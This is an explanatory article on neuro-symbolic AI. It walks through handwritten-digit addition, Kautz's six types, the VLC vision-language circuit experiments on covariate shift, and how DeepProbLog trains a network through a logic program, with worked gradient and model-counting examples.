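# Neuro-symbolic AI: designs between executed programs and end-to-end learning

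## Executed programs, trained networks and what lies between

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines symbolic programs with neural networks, and both take part in learning or in producing the output. A symbolic program is an explicit set of rules or instructions, with a defined meaning, that a machine executes exactly. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that learns its behaviour from examples. The combination is attractive because networks can handle photographs, speech and ordinary prose, for which nobody can write down the rules, while programs give the right answer every time on problems with rules that people can specify.

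### Adding two handwritten digits

Researchers often show the difference with a small task in which a system receives images of two handwritten digits and must output their sum. The images usually come from MNIST, a public collection of digits scanned in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels.

The addition itself takes one line of code: given whole numbers a and b, return a + b. That line is correct for all 100 pairs of digits and for much longer numbers that nobody has tried. But it cannot take an image as input. Somebody would first have to write rules that turn pixels into digits, and people write a 7 in too many ways for such rules to work well. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, illustrate the problem of scale with an even smaller picture, a 16-by-16 black-and-white grid, which can take 2^256 different forms, a number with 78 digits.

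End-to-end learning, at the other pole, trains one network to map raw input to final output, with no prescribed intermediate steps. Here the network receives both images and produces 19 scores, one for each possible sum from 0 to 18. Each training pair is labelled only with its sum, not with the individual digits. With enough pairs the network becomes good at the task, but nothing in the design requires any part of it to represent "3" or perform addition. If the training data omit one of the ten ordered pairs of digits that add up to 9, say 2 followed by 7, the network is not guaranteed to answer correctly when that pair appears. It also cannot add two-digit numbers without being given 199 outputs and retrained, whereas the one-line adder needs no change.

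Training works by gradient descent. A loss function expresses the network's error as a single number, which falls as the correct sum gets a higher score. For every weight, the training software computes how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. The method needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, which a program can prevent. If the network's best guess for an image is 3 and the adder receives that 3, a slight change to a weight will almost always leave both the guess and the sum unchanged, so the slope is zero. At some point the guess changes to 8 and the sum jumps.

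The symbolic part need not be smooth, because only the network's weights need gradients. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the opposite belief among the field's misconceptions. One method computes the probability of the correct sum from the network's probabilities for each digit, and this probability varies smoothly. Another reasons backwards from the known answer to digits that would explain it, and trains the network on those. A third runs a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, on slightly altered inputs and estimates a slope from the differences in the results.

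The technical term for a program's "defined meaning" is its semantics, which De Smet and De Raedt (2025) define for logical languages in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*. A language is a set of sentences built from symbols, an interpretation gives each symbol a value, and the semantics is a function that takes a sentence and an interpretation and returns a result. Their example is the sentence "happy implies coffee or publication". If happy and coffee are true and publication is false, the sentence is true, and anyone who knows the rules for "implies" and "or" will get the same result on paper. The possible values and results depend on the semantics chosen. In the fuzzy logic they describe, where values range from 0 to 1, the sentence is completely true when happy is 1 and coffee and publication are each 0.5, a case that cannot occur in Boolean logic because it has only true and false.

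Strictly speaking, a neural network is also a program that a machine executes, and every multiplication inside it has a defined result. But these definitions cover only the arithmetic on its weights, and no rule specifies how any particular weight relates to the digit seven.

### Why hand-written rules proved brittle

Symbolic methods dominated AI research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon produced an early success, a program called the Logic Theorist that proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In the 1970s and 1980s the leading product was the expert system, which combined a set of if-then rules drawn from specialists with an engine that applied them. MYCIN, with about 450 rules, diagnosed blood infections as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors. XCON worked out configurations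 for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers, and cut a job that had taken up to 90 days to about 90 minutes.

These systems worked, but engineers had to extract each rule from an expert and keep a growing set of rules consistent, and the systems had no way to handle cases outside their domain. Belle and Marcus attribute these difficulties to incomplete knowledge of almost every real domain, the scarcity of statements that hold without exception, and the need for sensory data. For example, a rule for recognizing a 7 fails when someone writes the digit with a bar through the stem. Probabilistic logics, which assign probabilities to statements, handled exceptions, but they scaled badly and mostly left open where the probabilities should come from.

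Neural networks could supply them. The idea of such networks was as old as symbolic AI, but they came to dominate image recognition only from about 2012, when large datasets and graphics processors made this possible. Attempts to combine the two approaches began earlier. KBANN, a system from 1994, inserted logical rules into a network and extracted rules from it after training.

### Learnability, exactness and inspectability

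The obvious hybrid for the digit task uses a network to classify each image separately and a program to add the two results. Whether it improves on a program or a trained network alone depends on what one wants, and three properties cover most of what people want.

Learnability is how much of its behaviour a system can acquire from data, and from how weak a training signal. The hand-written adder learns nothing from data, so it has no learnability. To measure learnability, one plots accuracy on unseen examples against the number of training examples, then repeats this with less informative labels. In the digit task, a label on every image is a strong signal and a label on the sum is a weaker one. Marra and colleagues describe a still weaker signal, in which the network is given three images with no numeric labels and only the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. A network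 can satisfy that rule by classifying every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. A learnability figure therefore means little unless the kind of label is stated, and the test has to check the predicted digits as well as the rule.

A computation is exact if it returns the result its rules define on every input. A proof can establish this, and so can checking every input when there are few, as with 100 pairs of digits. A score of 99.9% on a test set is not enough. When neither a proof nor an exhaustive check is available, one can look for counterexamples where learned behaviour tends to fail, such as on numbers longer than any in the training data, but this can only disprove exactness.

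A system can give wrong answers even when its adder is exact, because the digit reader can pass it wrong digits. Suppose the reader is right on 99% of images and its errors are independent. The adder then receives two correct digits 98% of the time. Adding two ten-digit numbers requires reading 20 images, and all 20 are read correctly only 82% of the time. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work up to mid-2026, Mättas, Järv and Tammet accordingly treat every guarantee as limited to a stated property under stated assumptions, never as a claim that the whole system is safe.

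Inspectability is whether a person or a machine can follow and check the steps that produced an output. It is the hardest of these properties to measure. Experimenters can test whether rerunning the recorded steps reproduces the output, whether correcting a step changes the output as it should, and how often readers of the record find a planted error. The hybrid adder does well on all three tests. If its record is "first image 3, second image 5, sum 8", a person who sees that the first image is really an 8 can correct it and get 13. The end-to-end network outputs only 19 scores, one for each possible sum, which don't show how it read either image.

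Marra and colleagues point out that the record is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. For example, it does not show why the network classified those pixels as a 3. Mättas and colleagues do not count a language model's written reasoning, such as a list of steps in plain English, as symbolic unless it has a formal structure that another procedure can execute or check.

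### What counts as neuro-symbolic

A language model with a code interpreter is now the test case for any definition of neuro-symbolic AI. When a user asks a chatbot for a statistic, the chatbot writes a short Python script, an ordinary interpreter runs it, and the chatbot reports the result.

On the strictest reading it is hard to see how. De Smet and De Raedt complain that the field has no generally accepted formal definition, and they offer one built on logic. A neurosymbolic model, in their account, is a logical language with a semantics plus a "belief function", usually a neural network, that weights each interpretation. Inference means combining the two. When the interpretations are finite in number, it comes down to a sum:

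F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω), taken over all interpretations ω

Here φ is the sentence, b is the belief, and l is the logic function, which is zero for every interpretation that the logic rules out. Suppose a network gives "happy" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" and "publication" 0.5 each, independently. The sentence about happiness fails only when a person is happy but has neither coffee nor a publication, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the sum is 0.8. De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 existing systems into this form, none of which is a chatbot that calls tools.

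Surveys define neuro-symbolic AI by its components. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, restrict the term to networks combined with symbolic parts such as solvers, logical rules or state-action schemas, and complain that authors often apply it to methods with no structured symbolic framework. Mättas and colleagues require an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations, and those operations must constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or inference. They class tool calling as "adjacent context" unless the model produces something executable or formally structured that a symbolic procedure then runs or checks. A Python script that an interpreter runs appears to meet this condition, but a web search does not.

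Belle and Marcus, who call the field a "broad church", count code interpreters in language-model systems as neuro-symbolic. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus extends the label to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Part of his evidence is a leaked source file of 3,167 lines, much of it one large if-then conditional with 486 branch points. But nearly every product that contains a network also has ordinary conditional code around it, so a definition this broad wouldn't distinguish neuro-symbolic systems from the rest. The argument for code interpreters is better because the code they execute computes part of the answer.

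If a neuro-symbolic system is one in which a trained network and a symbolic program both take part in learning or in producing the output, a chatbot qualifies whenever a code interpreter's result goes into its answer, so little can be inferred from the label. Belle and Marcus leave open, in a footnote, whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The two differ because the formula states conditions against which anyone can check an answer, while the interpreter carries out a script faithfully whether or not it is the right procedure. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) shows ChatGPT writing correct code for a measure of agreement between two raters, but wrong code for a question from CLEVR, a visual reasoning benchmark. *The RAIL Principles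 for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) adds that reliability depends on which tool the model selects and how it combines the results of several calls, and describes both as often brittle.

### Kautz's six types

The usual classification of the field comes from the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who sorted combinations of networks and symbolic methods into six types. Each type's name shows how its components are combined. Square brackets enclose a component that another uses as a subroutine, and a vertical bar marks a pipeline.

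| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro Symbolic | Symbols go in and symbols come out, with a network in between | Machine translation |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic procedure calls a network | AlphaGo, whose tree search calls networks that evaluate Go positions |
| Neuro\|Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols and a program reasons over them | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about images |
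| Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro | Symbolic knowledge shapes the training of a network | A network trained on problems that a computer algebra system has solved |
| Neuro_{Symbolic} | Rules determine the structure of a network or constrain its predictions | Logic Tensor Networks, which give logical formulas degrees of truth |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network carries out symbolic reasoning internally | Networks that compute inferences in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility |

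The digit reader that feeds an adder is Neuro|Symbolic. Many systems are harder to classify. Mättas and colleagues match their own nine patterns to Kautz's six and warn that one system can belong to several. They also had to add a category for tool use because they found none among the six. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, which lists Kautz's papers, now describes the subject as giving large language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools.

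### Four questions to ask of a design

Kautz's types describe how a system's neural and symbolic parts are connected, but not how far to trust the result. Four plainer questions help in judging that.

Programs differ in who or what wrote them. A person wrote the adder, and other people can review it before anyone relies on it. A chatbot writes a new script for each request, so the script is a network's output and can be wrong in the same ways as its other outputs. Other systems search for rules that fit the data.

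Neuro-symbolic designs differ in when and where the program runs. It may run only during training, so that the rules influence the network but don't control it afterward. It may run every time someone uses the system. It may also run inside the network, as a computation that the weights carry out.

Designs differ in what passes between the network and the program. The digit reader could pass a single digit for each image, which discards its uncertainty, or ten probabilities, which preserve it. A chatbot passes the text of a script. Whatever is passed must mean the same thing in the network and the program, and a number in the right range doesn't guarantee that. Marra and colleagues give the example of a network that receives 0.7 and 0.2 as the probabilities of two independent events. The probability of both is 0.14, but a generic network can learn to return some other number between 0 and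 1.

The simple hybrid has no checking step. Its addition is correct by construction, but the digits are added without being verified. Other designs compare each output with a specification, a formal statement of what the system must do. The check is only as reliable as the specification and the meanings of its symbols. For example, a sum can be arithmetically correct even if the system misread the digits.

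## A vision model whose answers are computed by a logic circuit

The simple hybrid needed a network trained specifically to recognise digits. A vision-language model, a large network that takes images and text as input and produces text, can often do this without further training because its original training covered digits, shapes, colours and road signs. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) built a hybrid around such a model, called VLC (Vision-Language Circuit). The model identifies the objects in an image, and a circuit, a formula stored as a graph of simple logical operations, then computes the answer from the objects' names.

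They tested how well different designs cope with covariate shift, a change in the inputs between training and use while the rule linking input to answer stays the same. In their main experiment, the test images contain more objects than the training images. Someone who has learned to add three-digit numbers can also add seven-digit ones, and the experiment tests whether a trained network can extend what it has learned in a similar way.

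### From an image to 920

In the addition task, an image shows two numbers, each a row of handwritten MNIST digits. VLC gives the model five worked examples, then the image and the question "What are the two numbers?" The prompt doesn't mention adding. In Chen and colleagues' example, the model replies "Answer: 640, 280".

Ordinary code extracts the two numbers and converts them to binary. Ten bits are enough for any three-digit number, so 640 becomes 1010000000 (512 + 128) and 280 becomes 0100011000 (256 + 16 + 8). The circuit adds these the way children learn to add on paper, from the right, with a carry. At position i it takes the two bits a and b and the incoming carry c, and computes

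xᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ
sᵢ = xᵢ XOR cᵢ
cᵢ₊₁ = (aᵢ AND bᵢ) OR (xᵢ AND cᵢ)

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The bit s goes into the sum, and the new carry moves one place left. In binary, 640 and 280 never have a 1 in the same position, so there is no carry and the output is 1110011000, which is 920. Another pair from the dataset, 809 and 489, needs carries. Both numbers end in a 1, so the last bit of the sum is 0 and a 1 moves left. The result is 1298.

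A tool called pySDD compiles these formulas into a sentential decision diagram, a type of circuit that can quickly compute some quantities that are otherwise slow to compute, such as the probability that a formula is true when each input has its own probability. VLC doesn't use this ability, because it gives the circuit one definite value per bit and takes the output. A short Python function does that equally well, and when Chen and colleagues replaced the XOR circuit with one, accuracy hardly changed. The circuit's special form is useful in systems that train a network through the logic, as DeepProbLog does. VLC also passes on only the model's best guess, so if the pixels fit 690 almost as well as 640, the circuit still receives just 640.

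### Training on three objects, testing on seven

The experiment used three tasks with very different rules. The first was the addition above. The second was to compute the XOR of a row of handwritten 0s and 1s, which is 1 when the number of 1s is odd. The third was to decide whether, in an image of coloured squares, triangles and circles, all objects of the same shape had the same colour. Each task had versions with three, five and seven objects per image (for addition, digits per number), and any training used only the three-object version, which had 10,000 training images.

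All five methods used the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters:

- The plain model, prompted with the rule in English and a few examples, answers directly.
- End-to-end fine-tuning continues the model's training on three-object images labelled with the final answer.
- Prism, a design from 2024, has the vision-language model describe the objects and a separate language model apply the rule.
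- ViperGPT has a language model write a Python program that calls vision models. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, introduced the method, and here GPT-4o wrote one program per task.
- VLC uses the compiled rule.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with three, five and seven objects.

| Method | Addition | XOR | Shapes and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 27.0 / 7.0 / 1.9 | 71.7 / 49.5 / 50.1 | 65.1 / 62.1 / 66.6 |
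| End-to-end fine-tuning | 79.7 / 2.5 / 1.4 | 99.8 / 46.6 / 52.0 | 100.0 / 64.3 / 57.8 |
| Prism | 50.2 / 46.2 / 30.7 | 51.1 / 50.2 / 50.5 | 58.3 / 55.1 / 56.4 |
| ViperGPT | 19.7 / 1.9 / 0.0 | 85.7 / 45.4 / 42.7 | 96.6 / 91.2 / 84.7 |
| VLC | 54.6 / 57.8 / 52.1 | 97.4 / 72.8 / 60.3 | 96.0 / 90.0 / 92.2 |

After fine-tuning on 10,000 images, the model was almost perfect at computing the XOR of three digits but no better than chance with five or seven, which shows that it hadn't learned XOR.

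End-to-end fine-tuning beats VLC on all three tasks when the test images look like the training images, by 25 points on addition. ViperGPT scores slightly higher than VLC on three and five coloured shapes. VLC also scores 60.3% on seven binary digits, which is low for a system whose rule is exact.

Prism is the cleanest comparison because it uses the same model and reading prompt as VLC and therefore reads the digits about equally well. On three binary digits, with nearly all the readings correct, Prism's language model scored 51.1% and VLC's circuit scored 97.4%. But Chen and colleagues had instructed that language model to output only "True" or "False", and the fine-tuned model had also learned from answers without explanations. Networks make fewer arithmetic mistakes when they write out the steps, and they tend to skip the steps when a problem is given as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking*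 (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 617 characters per response when the problems were typed and 32 when the same problems were images. Training models to write out their reasoning for images closed much of the gap. The low scores in the table are therefore stronger evidence about networks that answer without writing out the steps than about what networks can learn.

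ViperGPT failed for a different reason. GPT-4o wrote correct programs, but they began by calling an object detector that couldn't find the individual digits in the addition images. When CodeLlama-13B, a weaker model, wrote the programs, the addition program itself was wrong and accuracy fell to almost zero. ViperGPT was also about ten times slower than VLC on three-digit addition. VLC took about as long as the plain model, so the circuit adds almost no running time.

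### How reading errors pass through an exact rule

Chen and colleagues checked the circuit by feeding it the true labels, and it got every answer right. They then flipped labels at random, and accuracy fell as the number of wrong labels rose. A wrong label does more damage under some rules than others.

For XOR the damage can be calculated. Suppose the model reads each binary digit correctly with probability q, independently of the others. One misread digit flips the answer and a second one flips it back, so the answer is right whenever the number of misread digits is even. Write p = 1 − q for the chance of a misreading. If one expands (q + p)ⁿ and (q − p)ⁿ and adds them, the terms with an odd number of errors cancel and the others double. Since q + p = 1 and q − p = 2q − 1, the probability of a correct XOR of n digits is

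(1 + (2q − 1)ⁿ) / 2

For q = 0.95 and n = 7 this gives 74%, although the reader gets all seven digits right only 70% of the time. With fifty digits, the same reader would give 50.3%, barely better than a coin toss, even though the rule is perfect.

The formula fits VLC's weak result well. The model read all seven digits correctly in 48.8% of images, which implies a per-digit accuracy q of about 0.90 if errors are independent. With that q, the formula predicts 61% correct answers, and VLC scored 60.3%.

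Misreadings change the answer more often in addition, because two misread digits rarely cancel. VLC therefore gets the sum right almost exactly as often as it reads every digit correctly, 54.6% against 54.5% for three-digit numbers. Errors on different digits are clearly not independent here, since the model read ten digits without error slightly more often than six. Misreadings matter least in the shapes task. A single pair of same-shaped objects in different colours makes the answer "False", so misreading another object often doesn't change it. With seven objects, the model described every object correctly in only 62.4% of images, yet VLC answered 92.2% correctly.

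That gap matters for inspectability because, in at least 30% of those images, VLC reached the right answer from a record containing an error. Someone who checked only the answers would miss the error. Incorrect concepts behind correct answers become a much bigger problem when training rewards only the answer.

### Training the reader instead of the answer

If reading is the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on reading. Chen and colleagues did this with the same three-object images, now labelled with their objects instead of the final answer, and left the circuits unchanged.

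This training carried over to images with more objects far better than training on answers did. On XOR, VLC rose from 72.8% to 90.5% with five digits and from 60.3% to 83.8% with seven. On shapes it reached 99.2% and 97.4%. Three-digit addition rose from 54.6% to 86.5% (84.5% in an appendix table) and five-digit addition from 57.8% to 68.3%, but seven-digit addition gained only one point. The 83.8% on seven-digit XOR is higher than the 78% that the independence formula predicts from the new reading accuracy. Perhaps the remaining errors often come in pairs that leave the XOR unchanged, such as when the model swaps a neighbouring 0 and 1.

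The comparison with end-to-end fine-tuning shows that labels for every object are worth having, but it isn't quite fair, because they are a much stronger training signal than a single answer. Where such labels are too expensive, one can train the reader through the program, using only final answers, though the resulting system can be sensitive to image noise. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* tested this on sums of five MNIST digits. The best system trained this way scored 11 points higher than the best system whose reader was only prompted, but noise too faint to affect legibility reversed the order.

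The results were more mixed when Chen and colleagues changed the look of the objects instead of their number. When the digits were red or rotated by ten degrees, the end-to-end fine-tuned model stayed ahead of VLC with an untrained reader, for example by 78.8% to 56.2% on red digits in the addition task. VLC with a fine-tuned reader beat both there. On shapes, the end-to-end model fell from 99.97% to 79.8% with unfamiliar colours, while VLC with the fine-tuned reader kept 98.1%. VLC also fell to 80.6% with unfamiliar shapes.

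The main result also depends on the model. With InternVL3.5-8B in place of Qwen, end-to-end fine-tuning on three shapes gave 97.7% accuracy on seven, close to VLC's 98.0%. On seven-digit XOR, it gave 53.6%, near chance, while VLC reached 87.4% without fine-tuning. VLC still had the best score on every test with five or seven objects, but a network can evidently learn something that works like the rule for at least some rules.

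### Traffic rules

An appendix applies VLC to a more realistic problem. The system receives a dashcam image and decides which of four actions are safe: forward, stop, left and right. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts describe the scene, and the rules connect them to the actions. For example, a green light or a clear road permits going forward, a red light or a stop sign requires stopping, and stopping rules out going forward. An answer counts as correct only if it is correct for all four actions. The shifted test set contains combinations of actions that Chen and colleagues held out.

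Before fine-tuning, the model did not get all 21 concepts right in any image. After fine-tuning on 6,820 labelled images, it did so in 37.3% of ordinary test images and 31.9% of the shifted ones. If errors were independent, 37.3% would correspond to about 95% accuracy on each concept. VLC with this reader had the highest accuracy of all the methods on both sets, though the competition was weak, with Prism scoring 15.6% and 17.1%. End-to-end fine-tuning again lost much of its accuracy under the shift.

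### Who writes the rule

People supplied every rule in these experiments, and each task needed its own circuit. Chen and colleagues tried to automate the rule-writing by having a language model with 7 billion parameters write formulas from English descriptions, with five phrasings per rule. For three-digit XOR, all the attempts compiled, and the formulas agreed with the true rule on 80% of possible inputs. For three-digit addition, 40% compiled, and the formulas agreed on less than 1%. A stronger model would surely do better. The system in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) instead searches for a program that separates example images that fit a concept from those that don't.

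VLC is a late and deliberately plain member of a family of systems that began with questions about pictures of simple objects. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) turned the image into a table of objects and the question into a small program, then ran the program on the table. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (2019) learned visual concepts from images paired with questions and answers, without a label for each object. ViperGPT (2023) replaced the specially trained parts with general models and needed no further training. However, it needed human-written examples for each dataset, and its performance depended heavily on them, according to *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024). VLC trades ViperGPT's flexibility for a rule that someone has checked.

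In *Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026), a single model records the state of a visual puzzle, such as the positions of the walls, the box and the goal, and then writes a program that solves the puzzle from this record alone. When an answer looks doubtful, the model can inspect the image again and correct the record or the program separately. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 97.8% on a set of algorithmic puzzles, and from 35.5% to 49.1% on a harder set of visual logic questions. Most of the gain came from the inspection tools and code execution. The explicit record added about one percentage point on the first set and six on the second, and made the model write roughly two to three times as much.

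Nobody has checked these programs in advance, so Jin and colleagues tested whether they still work when the puzzle changes. They took 400 puzzles that the system's programs had answered correctly, edited each record so that the correct answer changed, and ran the same program again. The programs gave the right answer in 98.0% of cases on one benchmark and 93.5% on the other, so some had been right only for the original puzzle. VLC's adder doesn't have this problem, because its formulas define addition for every pair of inputs of the right length.

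### Newer models on the same kind of task

Chen and colleagues tested 2025 vision-language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models read the inputs more accurately, but the accuracy of their direct answers on five-digit XOR stayed around 50%. Much stronger models now exist, and several 2026 studies test them on parts of the same problem.

The closest match is a task in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (Madan, Haresh and colleagues, 2026), which is again XOR: the system must determine whether the number of pressed switches scattered across an image is odd or even. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on images with 2 to 10 switches, including written descriptions of where to look, and its accuracy fell steeply on images with 11 to 20. GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received only a few examples, also got worse as the images became more complex.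 These two models sometimes missed switches and sometimes appeared to detect them all but lost count.

The same study contains the best argument that a symbolic program may not be necessary. Madan and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network that looks at one patch of the image at a time and updates an internal state. It stayed accurate up to 20 switches, while a version that saw the whole image at once did not. The network had step-by-step labels during training, and it may not stay accurate at 200 switches. Still, the result suggests that part of the failure in the VLC experiment comes from how these models take in images.

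The best models no longer have trouble adding numbers given to them as text. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 typed problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216, and all their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. For seven-digit addition, a circuit now offers a guarantee more than a gain in accuracy. Models do less well when they must also work out the rule. In *VRIQ*, which tests this with visual puzzles, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still got 9% to 12% wrong after describing the picture correctly. A hand-written circuit can't help with these puzzles because nobody has supplied the rule.

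Reading has improved greatly too, but it isn't exact. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) asked models to transcribe short handwritten equations. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each copied about 94% of the correct equations without a mistake. For equations with one wrong digit, the figures dropped to 86% and 83%, respectively.

Part of that drop occurs because models sometimes correct wrong arithmetic when they should copy it. A model shown 37 × 9 = 533 sometimes writes 333, the true product, even though it reads the same 5 correctly when asked for that digit alone. Nine of the ten open models in the study made such "repairs" at least twice as often as expected from their ordinary misreadings. So did Claude Opus 5.5, with repairs in about 1% of its readings. VLC's addition images don't show a sum, so this error can't arise there. In a system for marking homework, however, the exact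 checker would receive 37 × 9 = 333 and mark the student's wrong answer as correct.

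## Training a network through a logic program: DeepProbLog

VLC's reader improved most when every object in its training images had a label. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for training a reader without such labels. In the digit task, the only labels are sums, but the network still learns to read single digits because a logic program that defines addition connects each sum to its digits.

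### Facts whose probabilities come from a network

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. In the standard ProbLog example, an earthquake occurs with probability 0.2 and a burglary with probability 0.1, and either one sets off a burglar alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, and if she hears it, she calls.

A proof of "Mary calls" is a set of facts from which the rules derive it. There are two proofs, one through the earthquake (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10) and one through the burglary (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). Adding them gives 0.15, which is too high because it double-counts the case where both events occur. To avoid this, ProbLog multiplies the probabilities within each combination of true and false facts, then adds up the results for the combinations in which Mary calls, which gives 0.14. This method is called weighted model counting. A "model"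 is a combination that makes the formula true, and its weight is its probability.

In ProbLog, probabilities such as 0.2 are part of the program. In DeepProbLog, they can also come from a neural network, through what Manhaeve and colleagues call a neural predicate. The program for adding the digits in two images has two lines. The first declares that a network takes an image and assigns a probability to each of the ten statements "this image shows 0" to "this image shows 9". The second is an ordinary rule: a number is the sum of two images if each image shows some digit and the two digits add up to that number. The program uses the same network for both images.

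### From a sum to a gradient

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that 0, 1 and 2 are the only digits. For image A the network gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and for image B 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The label is 3. Either A is 1 and B is 2, or A is 2 and B is 1. These explanations can't both be true, so their probabilities add up without double counting:

P(sum = 3) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41

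The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, −ln 0.41 = 0.89. It would be 0 if the network assigned probability 1 to a pair that adds up to 3.

Training needs the slope of the loss for each of the network's outputs. Write a₀, a₁, a₂ for the probabilities of A's digits and b₀, b₁, b₂ for B's. Then P = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, and since the slope of −ln P is −1/P times the slope of P,

∂L/∂a₀ = 0
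∂L/∂a₁ = −b₂/P = −0.5/0.41 = −1.22
∂L/∂a₂ = −b₁/P = −0.3/0.41 = −0.73

A negative gradient means the loss falls as that probability rises. The gradient for a₀ is zero because if A were 0, no digit in B could make the sum 3. Raising a₁ lowers the loss more than raising a₂ does because B looks more like a 2 than a 1. The network's prediction for one image therefore helps train its prediction for the other.

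The three probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't all rise. The network produces them with a softmax, a function that turns unrestricted scores into probabilities. The gradients for A's three scores are 0.10, −0.15 and 0.05, so a training step raises the score for 1 and lowers the scores for 0 and 2. The score for 2 falls, even though a₂ had a negative gradient, because the loss drops when probability moves from 2 to 1.

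If the network has misread B, this step can push its reading of A towards the wrong digit. Other examples correct such errors, because a sum of 0 can only be 0 + 0 and a sum of 4 can only be 2 + 2. Once the network recognises 0s and 2s, it can learn the 1s from sums of 1 and 3. With weaker labels than these, training can settle on wrong digits that still satisfy the rule.

DeepProbLog automates the calculation for any program. It selects the rules relevant to the label, rewrites them as a logical formula, and compiles the formula into a sentential decision diagram, the type of circuit that VLC also uses. It then replaces every "and" in the circuit with a multiplication and every "or" with an addition. Addition gives the correct probability because compilation ensures that the branches of an "or" are never true together. Each node computes its probability and the derivatives of that probability,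 using the usual rules for sums and products, and backpropagation uses these derivatives to compute the gradients for the network's weights. The circuit's structure depends on the label but not on the images, so 19 circuits, one for each sum from 0 to 18, are enough for the whole training set.

### Results with little training data

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019), an extended account, compared the system with a plain convolutional network trained on the same images and sums. The table gives the percentage of sums each got right on test images.

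| Task | Training examples | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| One-digit numbers | 300 | 23.6 | 67.2 |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9 | 95.2 |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3 | 87.2 |
| Two-digit numbers | 150 | 0.8 | 72.7 |

The plain network has to learn the right output for 100 pairs of digits, or 10,000 combinations when the numbers have two digits each. DeepProbLog's network only has to tell ten digits apart. With 300 examples, DeepProbLog's results had a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. After a small change to the program, a network trained on one-digit sums scored 93.4% on two-digit sums with no further training.

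The rule also made training less sensitive to wrong labels. When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 60% of the sums with random numbers, the plain network's accuracy fell to 52.7%, while DeepProbLog's fell only to 92.9%. Adding a rule to the program that treats an unknown fraction of the labels as random raised DeepProbLog's accuracy to 94.1%, and the fraction was estimated during training at 0.618.

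These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were tiny, with tens of thousands of weights, and only one of the two systems was given the definition of addition. The comparison therefore measures how much training data a known rule can replace, which was a lot on this task.

### Why exact counting becomes expensive

Six pairs of digits add up to 13. With two-digit numbers, 64 pairs add up to 135, and each further digit multiplies the possibilities by about ten, as van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) point out in *A-NeSI*. In general, weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, the class of counting problems where each solution is quick to check. No known method solves #P-hard problems quickly in all cases.

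Compilation concentrates the hard computation in one step but doesn't remove it. Evaluating a finished circuit takes time proportional to its size, but that size can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. In *KLay*, Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) report circuits of 776 nodes for one-digit sums, 12,660 for two-digit sums and 1,015,867 for three-digit sums.

Although the general problem is hard, long addition is easier than these figures suggest, because its columns affect each other only through the carry. One can work from the right and keep just two probabilities per column: that all digits so far match the label with a carry of 0, and that they match with a carry of 1. Each column involves at most 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, so two 15-digit numbers involve at most 3,000, whereas listing all the pairs that add up to the label would involve around 10¹⁵.

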